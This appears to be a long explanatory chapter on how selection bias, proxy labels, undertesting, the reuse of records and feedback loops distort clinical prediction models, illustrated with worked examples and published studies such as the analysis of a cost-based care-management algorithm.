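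If a patient's chance of being recorded depends only on predictors in the model, r₁ equals r₀, the last term is zero, and the dataset preserves the risk. For example, a database with too many old people will still show the right risk at each age if age is the only reason for the imbalance. The model must also include age and be flexible enough to fit both the many old patients and the few young ones.

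If the chance of being recorded also depends on the outcome, the log-odds shift by the logarithm of the ratio of the recording rates. In the diabetes example, the ratio is 31.5/24.3, or about 1.3, so the log-odds rise by 0.26. A person whose true risk is 10% will get a prediction of 12.6%, and one whose true risk is 40% will get 46%. When the ratio is the same for everyone, the ranking of patients and the AUC don't change, and a developer who knows the ratio can correct the predictions by subtracting 0.26 from the model's constant.

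The ranking of patients by risk can change when illness affects participation more in some groups than in others. Suppose the true risk of an illness is 20% for older people and 15% for younger people. If illness makes older people 60% less likely to join a study but younger people only 20% less likely, the risk among those who join will be about 9% for older people and 12% for younger people. A model trained on these participants will rank younger people as being at higher risk.

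A future outcome can't affect who joins a study, but something the model leaves out can affect both participation and the outcome. A frail man may decline an invitation to take part and die five years later. If frailty is not among the predictors, the dataset will contain too few deaths among people with the same predictor values as him.

Developers sometimes create the same shift deliberately. When few patients in the training data have the outcome, they may duplicate those patients' records until the groups with and without the outcome are equal in size. If 10% have the outcome, this multiplies the odds of the outcome by nine, so a patient with a 10% risk gets a prediction of 50%. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites earlier research in which such models systematically overestimated risk and standard recalibration did not fully correct the problem.

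Heart-risk scores show how hard it is to detect selection in a dataset. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes a score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, built from the records of 7.89 million patients of English general practices. *External validation of the accuracy of cardiovascular risk prediction tools* tested QRISK3 on UK Biobank participants with and without psoriatic disease and found that it often overestimated risk. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) tested three scores on UK Biobank and found the same tendency. The reason may be that people heading for heart disease were less likely to volunteer, but the scores may also be too high for ordinary patients, for instance because treatment has improved. If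 the volunteers are the reason, adjusting the score to fit UK Biobank would make it underestimate risk in the clinic.

The score has also underestimated risk. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* applied it to 374,917 patients whose doctors had found no cause for their chest pain. Chest pain is not one of the score's predictors. The score ranked these patients well, with an AUC of 0.79, but the average predicted risk was about half the observed risk. Millions of records had given a precise estimate of the average risk among people with the same predictor values, but that estimate was too low for those who also had unexplained chest pain.

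### The demand for more data

Lyle, Samuel and Lucassen (2026), in *From Scale to Situated*, argue that health researchers nevertheless tend to assume that enough data will "iron out" such problems. In early 2022 they interviewed 26 UK researchers who work with large health datasets, for a study originally designed around environmental sustainability. One interviewee said, "Our data will not catch up with the power of the algorithm", and another wanted to store everything. Lyle and colleagues describe a "productive gap" between the data that algorithms can process and the data available to researchers. When a model disappoints, researchers can blame the shortage of data and collect more instead of questioning the approach.

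The interviews are better evidence that researchers want more data than that they believe more data removes bias. The phrase "iron out" comes from Lyle and colleagues, and none of the researchers they quote says that a larger dataset would correct for who is missing. Most wanted more data for the sound reason that complex models need many examples. Some also described problems that more data can't solve, such as ten laboratories processing the same scans and getting roughly ten different answers. The 26 interviewees were volunteers from the 145 researchers and consortia the team invited.

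Lee and Viswanath (2020), in *Big Data in Context*, use "data chauvinism" to mean overconfidence in the size of datasets and "data absenteeism" to mean the lack of data from underprivileged groups. They cite a study of 51 American biobanks in which Hispanics and Latinos made up 7% of participants but 18% of the population. If the biobanks doubled in size by recruiting in the same way, the share would probably stay near 7%.

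### What size does buy

Researchers still have good reasons to want large datasets. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 people will probably contain no cases, while 7.89 million records will contain about 800. Large datasets also reduce overfitting, which happens when a model learns coincidences in its training data. If only ten patients in the data died and four of them happened to be left-handed, a model might treat left-handedness as a risk factor. With 10,000 deaths, a coincidence that large would be very unlikely.

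A biased dataset can be the better choice for studying a small group. Suppose that a random survey of 1,000 adults is available alongside the 250,000 hospital records from the diabetes example. The survey is better for the whole region, with a standard error of about 1 point against the hospital records' error of 2.6. But an ethnic minority that makes up 1% of the region will have only about ten members in the survey, so the standard error for that group is over 9 points. The hospitals will have records on about 2,500 of them, and if the bias is similar, the error is still about 2.6 points. Bradley and colleagues consider it an open question whether methods that borrow information across groups would make small, careful surveys the better choice for small groups too.

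Cox and colleagues add that a large dataset lets researchers check whether a finding holds across ages, ethnic groups and social classes. Some datasets are also nearly complete. The UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry covers nearly everyone in the country with the disease, which makes the middle term in Meng's formula very small.

### Repairing selection

Inverse probability weighting corrects for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to be recorded. In the diabetes example, each recorded adult with diabetes would count 1/0.315 times and each recorded adult without it 1/0.243 times, which brings the estimate back to 10%. But the recording rates can't be estimated from the hospital records alone.

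van Alten and colleagues estimated each volunteer's chance of joining UK Biobank from facts that also appear in the census, including age, education, region, employment and self-reported health. Their weights removed 87% of the bias, on average, in associations between yes-or-no variables. When they tested the method by leaving the two variables in an association out of the weights, it still removed about 69%. This suggests that weights can partly correct for factors they don't include, though it can't show that they would do so for something like personality, which the census does not record.

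Weighting also makes estimates less precise. After weighting, the 491,268 volunteers provided about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000. A few people with extreme weights can dominate a result, a problem that *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* describes in a biobank linked to a Californian health system.

Weighted results can depend on which outside data the researchers use. Stamatakis and colleagues had earlier weighted UK Biobank with a much smaller health survey and found only small changes in how lifestyle relates to mortality. The census weights gave mostly similar results, but they raised the hazard ratio for people who did no physical activity, compared with the most active, from 1.34 to 2.03.

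Weighting gives the right answer only if the variables used to calculate the weights account for every link between taking part and the outcome, and if every kind of person had some chance of taking part. Weights cannot represent a group that has no members in the data. Meng doubts that weights can ever make a large self-selected dataset as good as a random sample of the same size. Weighting may still make the dataset good enough for a particular use.

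Linkage repairs selection by adding facts from other databases. A hospital that records only the deaths on its own wards can link its patients to the national death register, and the man who went home and died on day 20 will no longer count as a survivor. Cox and colleagues warn that linkage can introduce its own bias, especially when the databases don't share a unique identifier for each person. Without one, the hospital would have to match names, birth dates and addresses. If people who move often are harder to match and also more likely to die, the linked data will still count some of those who died as survivors.

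## What is a model predicting when its outcome is a stand-in?

A model trained on a stand-in predicts the stand-in. When a hospital links its files to a death register, the label is nearly the same as what the hospital wants to know, but death is unusual in this respect. Nobody records a patient's need for care, for example, so a developer who wants to predict need (the target) has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place, such as the cost of care. The outcome label is then the recorded value of the proxy, such as the $6,200 that an insurer paid for one patient last year. That figure may be wrong because a claim went missing, but even an accurate figure may be a poor guide to how much care the patient needed.

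### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. They obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with later outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital.

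The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. Using the scores for this meant assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most and also cost most.

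At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

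Both results hold because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, $1,801 less a year was spent on care for Black patients than for White patients. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, through transport, work and child care, and that discrimination and mistrust also play a part. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted these costs accurately had to underestimate Black patients' needs.

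To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same predictors, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

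| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences in accuracy were modest. The share of Black patients almost doubled from the top row to the bottom. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice of label mattered so much.

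Doctors corrected only a little of the error. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

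Predicting cost made some sense because the programme was partly meant to save money. For an insurer that only wants to set next year's budget, cost is the target and the original algorithm is a good model for both groups.

### Seven ways to check a proxy

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to algorithms. They call the unobservable thing a construct and the chosen way of measuring it an operationalisation, and they argue that many harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between the two. They treat construct validity, which is how well the measure captures the construct, as a matter of degree. They divide it into seven aspects and apply five of them to models that use cost to measure need.

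| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Mostly, since sicker patients tend to cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Discriminant validity | Does the measure track something it should not? | Yes, since few of the selected patients were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average |
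| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor the model? | Poorly, since Black and White patients with the same predicted cost differed in health |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Fewer places go to Black patients, which widens existing gaps |

The other two are convergent validity, which is agreement with established measures of the same construct, and hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements support well-founded beliefs about the construct.

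Adebamowo and colleagues, who want a separate ethical review of what health data represent, doubt that such checks would have helped. They say the algorithm would have passed a conventional evaluation of validity, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That is true if the evaluation only compares predicted costs with actual costs. But comparing the scores with patients' blood pressure and kidney function is also an ordinary validity check, and the algorithm failed it. This check required no new theory, but someone with the health records had to think of comparing them with the scores.

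### When untested patients count as healthy

A diagnosis is also an imperfect stand-in for illness, though it seems much closer than a bill. Doctors have to suspect an illness before they test for it, and developers often label untested patients as healthy. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study the effects of testing some groups less than others. They call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and use "undertesting" for a difference between patients at equal risk.

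Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. The tests are accurate, but doctors test more of the ill people in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill, tested and labelled ill | 80 | 50 |
| Ill, untested and labelled healthy | 20 | 50 |
| Risk the model learns | 8% | 5% |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |

The developers then check the model on another 1,000 people from each group, whom the same doctors have tested in the same way. The model predicts 80 cases in group A and 50 in group B, which match the recorded numbers. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 1 in both groups, so calibration looks perfect. If the doctors had tested everyone, the ratio would have been 1.25 in group A and 2 in group B. The model also seems slightly able to pick out ill people, with an AUC of 0.56 on the recorded labels. Its true AUC is 0.5,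 because its only input is group and the illness is equally common in both.

If the tests are accurate, the recorded risk is the true risk multiplied by the share of ill people who get tested. Here that is 10% × 0.8 = 8% in group A and 10% × 0.5 = 5% in group B. A modeller who has only the labels can't tell whether group B is healthier or its doctors test less.

Suppose a clinic uses the model to offer tests to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 6%. The clinic will invite everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If people in group B cannot get tested any other way, next year's records will contain no cases from group B, and a model retrained on those records will predict zero risk for that group.

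The model can treat the groups differently only if its predictors help it to tell them apart. Otherwise it would learn a risk of 6.5% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for each group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this condition with medical images by relabelling a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. Performance on correctly labelled images did not fall significantly when a network could distinguish the groups only with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, performance on the mislabelled group fell more as the groups became easier to distinguish. Networks can recognise race from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.9, so X-ray models are in the range where such labelling errors matter.

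Undertesting also does not always distort how a model ranks patients. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, the groups' AUCs diverged when doctors missed cases in the higher-risk group, but differed by at most 0.01 when doctors missed cases in the lower-risk group. The simulated doctors were more likely to test riskier patients, so they missed the mildest cases, which preserved the order of risk. The predicted risks could still be too low.

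In MIMIC-IV, a set of Boston hospital records that many researchers use to train clinical models, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood cultures, blood counts, chest X-rays and several other tests. Some definitions of sepsis depend on doctors ordering a blood culture, so fewer cultures can mean fewer recorded cases. But some of these differences may not be undertesting. In the Boston emergency visits, for example, most of the gap in blood counts disappeared among matched patients.

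### Blood tests for everyone

To find out how many cases the records miss, researchers need test results that don't depend on a doctor's suspicion. UK Biobank has them because it tested participants' blood when they joined. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants, looking for blood sugar in the diabetes range, reduced kidney function, and haemoglobin low enough for anaemia.

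| Result in the disease range | No record of the condition at enrolment | Of those, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

A missing record doesn't prove that a doctor missed the condition, because one abnormal result is not a diagnosis and a doctor may reasonably leave a borderline value alone. UK Biobank remeasured 452 people with unrecorded anaemia-range values some years later, and only 26% were still in the range. But many people still had no diagnosis after a doctor's own test. Among people with unrecorded low kidney function, only 37% had a diagnosis within a year of an abnormal result in primary care.

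Because of these gaps, a model trained to predict "new" diabetes records is partly predicting when a doctor will notice high blood sugar that is already there. Of the participants who received their first diabetes record in the year after joining, 48% already had blood sugar in the diabetes range when they joined.

Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose people without a diagnosis for testing. When the models could pick 10% of these people, those trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values than those trained on blood results. The researchers also judged success by blood results, which favours the models trained on them, but this is the right standard for a clinic that wants to find abnormal blood values. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at ranking people by whether they had anaemia-range values at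 the start, so a developer who tested the models against future records would have chosen the wrong one.

Doctors recorded anaemia within five years 11 percentage points more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived fifth, and 14 points more often in non-white than in white participants. How far the results were below the threshold didn't explain these differences. A developer therefore can't correct labels by assuming that records always miss more illness among disadvantaged people.

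### Is every ground truth a construction?

Machine-learning researchers often call their labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, object that people construct all such labels, including direct measurements, and could have constructed them differently. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. After they merged the types into five, a new model was 92% accurate. Which labels are right depends on what the people planning a landing need to distinguish. In another example, the compilers of a well-known dataset classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and later users can't tell which ones these were. Labelling untested patients as healthy also hides the unknown cases, but is less cautious.

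They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, as Obermeyer's team did with its three labels. They also propose the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a model is reliable only in a particular context.

Their claim is true of every label, so a hospital can't use it to decide which labels to worry about. It helps to ask how much the labels would differ if another careful team had made them.

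| Label | What people decide | How much another team's labels might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | The period, and which registers to search | Hardly at all, if both teams search thoroughly |
| Bacteria in a blood culture | Whom to test and when, and which bacteria to dismiss as contamination | Little among tested patients, but possibly a lot among the rest |
| Anaemia | The haemoglobin threshold | Mainly for people near the threshold |
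| Pneumonia on an X-ray report | Whether a possible pneumonia counts | Considerably |
| "Poor" outcome after psychosis | The scale and the cut-off | Considerably |

A careful recorder has much less room for judgment when recording a death or a positive culture than when deciding whether a patient meets a cut-off on a rating scale. This difference also affects claims about accuracy. *How to Build Less Biased Algorithms*, a 2024 commentary in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, argues that an algorithm's measured accuracy is not an objective measure of its real-world performance, because people made the ground truth used to measure it. That warning has less force for a model of 30-day deaths, because its accuracy will depend little on who compiled the labels, though it may still change with the patients.

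A label that requires little judgement can still be a poor proxy. Two accountants would agree on a patient's costs to the dollar, yet cost was a bad measure of need. Patients' ratings of their own knee pain depend far more on judgement, but they helped researchers find damage that the standard grade had missed. A hospital therefore has to ask both how much a label depends on judgement and whether it measures the right thing.

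### Repairing the label

The simplest repair is to change the label. This assumes the new label follows the target more closely in every group the model will serve. Predicting the number of chronic conditions instead of dollars spent brought the algorithm closer to need, but a condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients in the study had more undiagnosed illness, the count also understated their needs, and the true gap was larger than the researchers measured.

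Developers can also combine several labels, as the manufacturer did with health and cost. Choosing the weights is partly a judgement about what the programme is for. Combining labels cancels errors only when some labels are too high and others too low. If poor access lowers a group's recorded costs by 20% and its recorded illnesses by 10%, any weighted average of the two will be between 10% and 20% too low.

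Testing a random subset of people avoids relying on doctors' suspicions. If the clinic in the example tests 200 people chosen at random from each group, it should find about 20 ill in each and estimate a risk near 10% for both. The standard error of each estimate is about 2 points, so the estimates for groups A and B could easily differ by 3 points by chance. For an illness that affects one person in 1,000, 200 tests will usually find nobody. The method assumes that the test is accurate and that people who refuse it are as likely to be ill as those who accept.

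When nobody can pay for random tests, researchers can try to model who gets tested. A crude way to do this is to train only on tested patients. Suppose doctors tested 800 people in group A and 500 in group B without regard to how ill they looked, and found 80 and 50 cases. The model would correctly learn a risk of 10% for each group. But if the doctors had tested only the 200 people in each group who looked most unwell and found the same cases, the model would learn risks of 40% and 25%. It would then greatly overestimate the risk for everyone else, unless its predictors included whatever the doctors had noticed.

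Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, use the untested patients as well.

1. They train a model of illness on the tested patients, and a separate model of each patient's chance of a test.
2. They give each untested patient a provisional probability of illness instead of the label "healthy".
3. They retrain the model of illness on the test results and these probabilities, with a term that lowers the estimates for untested people who resemble those whom doctors usually test.
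4. They repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The method narrowed the gap between groups without lowering the AUC, both in simulations and on a sepsis task with real patients but simulated testing rules. It assumes that the predictors include every cause of the illness, so that group membership affects testing but has no separate effect on illness. If group B really were healthier for some unrecorded reason, the method could wrongly raise that group's predicted risk. It also provides no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

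Older methods for incomplete labels often assume that every ill person has the same chance of a recorded diagnosis. This assumption did not hold in UK Biobank. Jeong and colleagues ranked participants with diabetes-range blood sugar by their likelihood of being diagnosed, estimated from their earlier records. The share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest.

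*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model for diseases that get worse over time. The model treats each patient as moving from no disease to early and then late disease, through stages that only testing reveals. It uses the timing and results of tests to estimate how many people in a less tested group would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as a reference group. It assumes that nobody recovers, that tests are never wrong, that testing rates don't change over time, that early disease advances at the same rate in everyone, and that late disease prompts testing equally in both groups.

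The researchers applied the method to chronic kidney disease in British records, where people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months. For people without diabetes, the ratio of observed to expected diagnoses was 1.55 with an ordinary model and 1.01 with the corrected one. But nobody can observe the diagnoses these people would have had with more testing, so the "observed" number is itself an estimate from the hidden Markov model. The ratio of 1.01 shows only that the prediction model agrees with that estimate. In simulated patients whose true illness was known, the method brought the ratio from 1.34 to 1.02, and it still did better than the ordinary model when the researchers broke some of its assumptions. Checking whether the assumptions hold for real patients would require kidney tests on a random sample of people without diabetes.

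## Can data recorded for one purpose support decisions made for another?

Data recorded for one purpose can often support decisions made for another, but only after extra work, and the records may lack facts that the new decision depends on. This problem remains even when the outcome labels are correct. A hospital may know exactly which of its pneumonia patients died, but it kept their records to treat them and to get paid. A model's builders want to use those records to decide where the next patient should be treated.

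### A ban or a price?

van der Lei (1991), in *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records*, gave the strictest answer. He held that people should use data only for the purpose for which they collected them, and called this the first law of medical informatics. Peek and Rodrigues (2018), in *Three controversies in health data science*, give his reason, which is that people easily misinterpret health data outside the context of their collection. His law concerns accuracy, unlike the legal duties to state why one is collecting data.

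Van der Lei did not follow his own law literally, which would rule out most clinical prediction models, since hospitals rarely record data in order to train one. In his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, he built HyperCritic, a program that read Dutch general practitioners' electronic records and commented on how they treated high blood pressure. The doctors had not kept their records for that purpose. He warned that such reuse needs "utmost care".

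HyperCritic did fairly well compared with eight physicians who reviewed the same records. At least six of the eight agreed with 240 of the group's comments, and HyperCritic made 98 of those. It also made 31 comments that none of the physicians had thought of, and at least six physicians accepted 20 of them.

The program's main limitation came from the records' original purpose. The records described what the doctor did but seldom why. If a patient had both high blood pressure and anxiety, the record might not show which of the two a beta-blocker was for. The designers of the record systems had expected them to be used for sending claims to insurers, so visits and procedures had codes, but the doctor's reasoning was in free text that HyperCritic couldn't interpret. Van der Lei therefore never let the program criticise a test merely because the record gave no reason for it.

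Berg and Goorman (1999), in *The contextual nature of medical information*, do not rule out reuse. They argue that information is always entangled with the context that produced it, but that people can disentangle it with work. Their "law of medical information" is that disentangling takes more work the further the information has to travel and the more varied the contexts in which people will use it. A nurse on the same ward can use a blood pressure of 95 as it stands, because she knows the cuffs and the patient. A doctor at another hospital needs to know which arm the nurse used and whether the patient was lying down. A modeller who pools data from 50 hospitals needs the same facts from all of them, in the same format.

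Berg and Goorman then ask who does this work and who benefits from it. If recording the arm, posture and cuff size takes a minute per reading, a ward that takes 200 readings a day uses more than three hours of nursing time on it, mostly for the benefit of a modeller elsewhere. The nurses therefore have little reason to fill in the extra fields carefully.

In *Production-Contextual Clinical Information*, Galster (2013) used observation and focus groups in a Danish cardiology department to study the background that staff need to understand clinical information. He found that this background was extensive, mostly not numerical and hard to structure, and concluded that a general standard for recording it may be impossible. The study covered only one department, but it gives some reason to doubt that a longer form would always capture enough background.

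The difficulty of reusing data also varies a lot with the new use. Peek and Rodrigues cite a study in which some primary care physicians updated the patient's problem list at 5% of visits and others at 60%. A researcher who counts illnesses from these lists would mostly be measuring the doctors' habits, but one who only wants to know whether a patient visited in March can use the same records without correction.

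### What a billing code is good for

The most commonly reused data are billing codes, the standard labels for diagnoses and procedures that hospitals send to insurers to get paid. They are cheap to obtain, cover many patients and look the same in every hospital. In Berg and Goorman's terms, people have already done the work of making the codes usable outside the place where they were recorded, because payment depended on it. But they did that work for insurers. Van der Lei uses billing codes as his example of why reuse needs care, because money can affect how often a diagnosis appears, as it did when practices had incentives to look for depression.

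Coding for payment can affect a prediction. In an invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year and codes each as "simple" or "complicated". The insurer then raises its payment for complicated cases, so the hospital's coders look harder for complications and move 200 patients from "simple" to "complicated".

| | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the change** | | | |
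| Simple | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Complicated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| **After the change** | | | |
| Simple | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Complicated | 400 | 60 | 15% |

Eighty patients die in each year, yet pneumonia seems to have become less deadly in both groups because the 200 patients recoded from simple to complicated had a 10% risk of death, which is high for a simple case and low for a complicated one. A model trained on the earlier codes will predict 110 deaths in the second year instead of 80, though the new codes may be more accurate.

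Billing records work better when the new question depends on a fact the insurer also needed. Peek and Rodrigues describe a study that linked records from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, to registers of cancers and deaths for 10.9 million people. Cancer was 24% more common among people who had had a CT scan, after adjustment for age, sex and year of birth. An insurer has to know whether a scan took place, so the records of scans are probably reliable.

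Some patients may have been scanned because of symptoms from a cancer that nobody had found yet, in which case the cancer led to the scan. The researchers left out anyone diagnosed within a year of the scan, but Peek and Rodrigues point out that some cancers may take longer to be found. A ban on reusing data would have avoided this source of error, but it would also have prevented the study, and earlier estimates of the radiation risk had relied largely on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan.

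### Outcomes under the care that patients received

For prediction, the most serious mismatch is between the care past patients received and the care a doctor is now choosing. Records show what happened to patients under the treatment they got, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what would happen at home.

The best-known case is a 1990s research project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment made them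 less likely to die than other patients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but nobody could see whether they had learned the same rule, so the team chose a logistic regression instead. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model that lets doctors inspect the effect of each predictor. They found the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The project team had found the rule during development because one of their methods happened to be readable, so the case doesn't show that a model harmed anyone.

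Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients with condition A and 1,000 with condition B. Condition A kills 20% of patients who go without treatment and 5% of those in intensive care, and the hospital has always sent everyone with A to intensive care. Condition B kills 10%, wherever the patient is. The records and the decision then involve different risks:

risk in the records = P(death | condition, with the care the hospital gave)

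risk for the decision = P(death | condition, if the patient goes home)

Suppose a hospital admits every patient with condition A or B. Patients with B have a 10% risk of death whether they are admitted or sent home. Patients with A have a 5% risk if admitted and a 20% risk if sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records will rate A as the safer condition, because the records only cover admitted patients. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will send home all the patients with A, and 200 in every 1,000 of them will die instead of 50.

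Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem. As long as the hospital keeps treating everyone with A in intensive care, the predictions of 5% and 10% are perfectly calibrated, and the AUC is 0.59, the highest possible with this one predictor. The AUC falls to 0.40, worse than chance, only once the hospital acts on the predictions.

Removing A as a predictor doesn't help either, because the model will then give all 2,000 patients a risk of 7.5% and the hospital will send everyone home. The doctor needs to know that patients with A have a 20% risk without intensive care, but that number is not in the records because every patient with A received intensive care.

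### When predictions change the data

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the outcomes that people later use to judge the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong.

When doctors act on a model's warnings, the outcomes they prevent can make the model's later training data misleading. In one example, a model warns up to six hours ahead that a patient with sepsis may develop dangerously low blood pressure, so that doctors can give fluids and hydrocortisone early. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 40%, doctors treat all of them, and only 20 develop low blood pressure. The model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although 40 patients would have developed low blood pressure without the warning. If the hospital retrains the model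 on these patients, it will learn a risk of 20%. Doctors who act only on risks above 30% will then stop treating such patients early, and 40 in 100 will develop low blood pressure again.

Treatment can also change what the data show over a period of years. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, use the heart-risk score QRISK3 as an example. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which lower the patient's risk. A score retrained on data from these patients would underestimate the risk of similar people who have not yet been prescribed statins.

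In the other, the prediction is self-fulfilling. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get ECMO, and she dies. After some years, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO may have improved greatly in the meantime, but the hospital's data can't show whether it would now help these patients, because none of them received it.

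Doctors could make self-fulfilling predictions long before they had prediction models. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients then die, as predicted. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. One patient might have woken up if the doctors had continued treatment, and another would have died a week later anyway. The records show a correct prediction of death for both, so nobody can learn from them how often the doctors were wrong.

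### Harm that raises the AUC

A model can harm patients without losing accuracy, so a hospital may not notice the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after a hospital starts using it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before.

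One example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital may want to spare patients who will soon die. It trains a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and stops treating those with a poor prognosis. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

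With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the effect looks like this.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction of six-month survival | 60% | 40% | |
| Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Survival when only slow-growing tumours are treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model ranks patients more accurately than before because the group it rated as worse off is now much worse off.

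The proof applies under these conditions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the predictor each have only two possible values.
- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which separates the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the AUC can't fall. When the predicted outcome is survival, this covers any treatment that helps everyone to some degree. The new policy is harmful whenever it withdraws the treatment from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that it hurts. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past patients, so even a successful external validation doesn't guarantee that using the model will help.

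A change in the AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before.

| Earlier practice | Practice with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
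| Treat no one | Treat only those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

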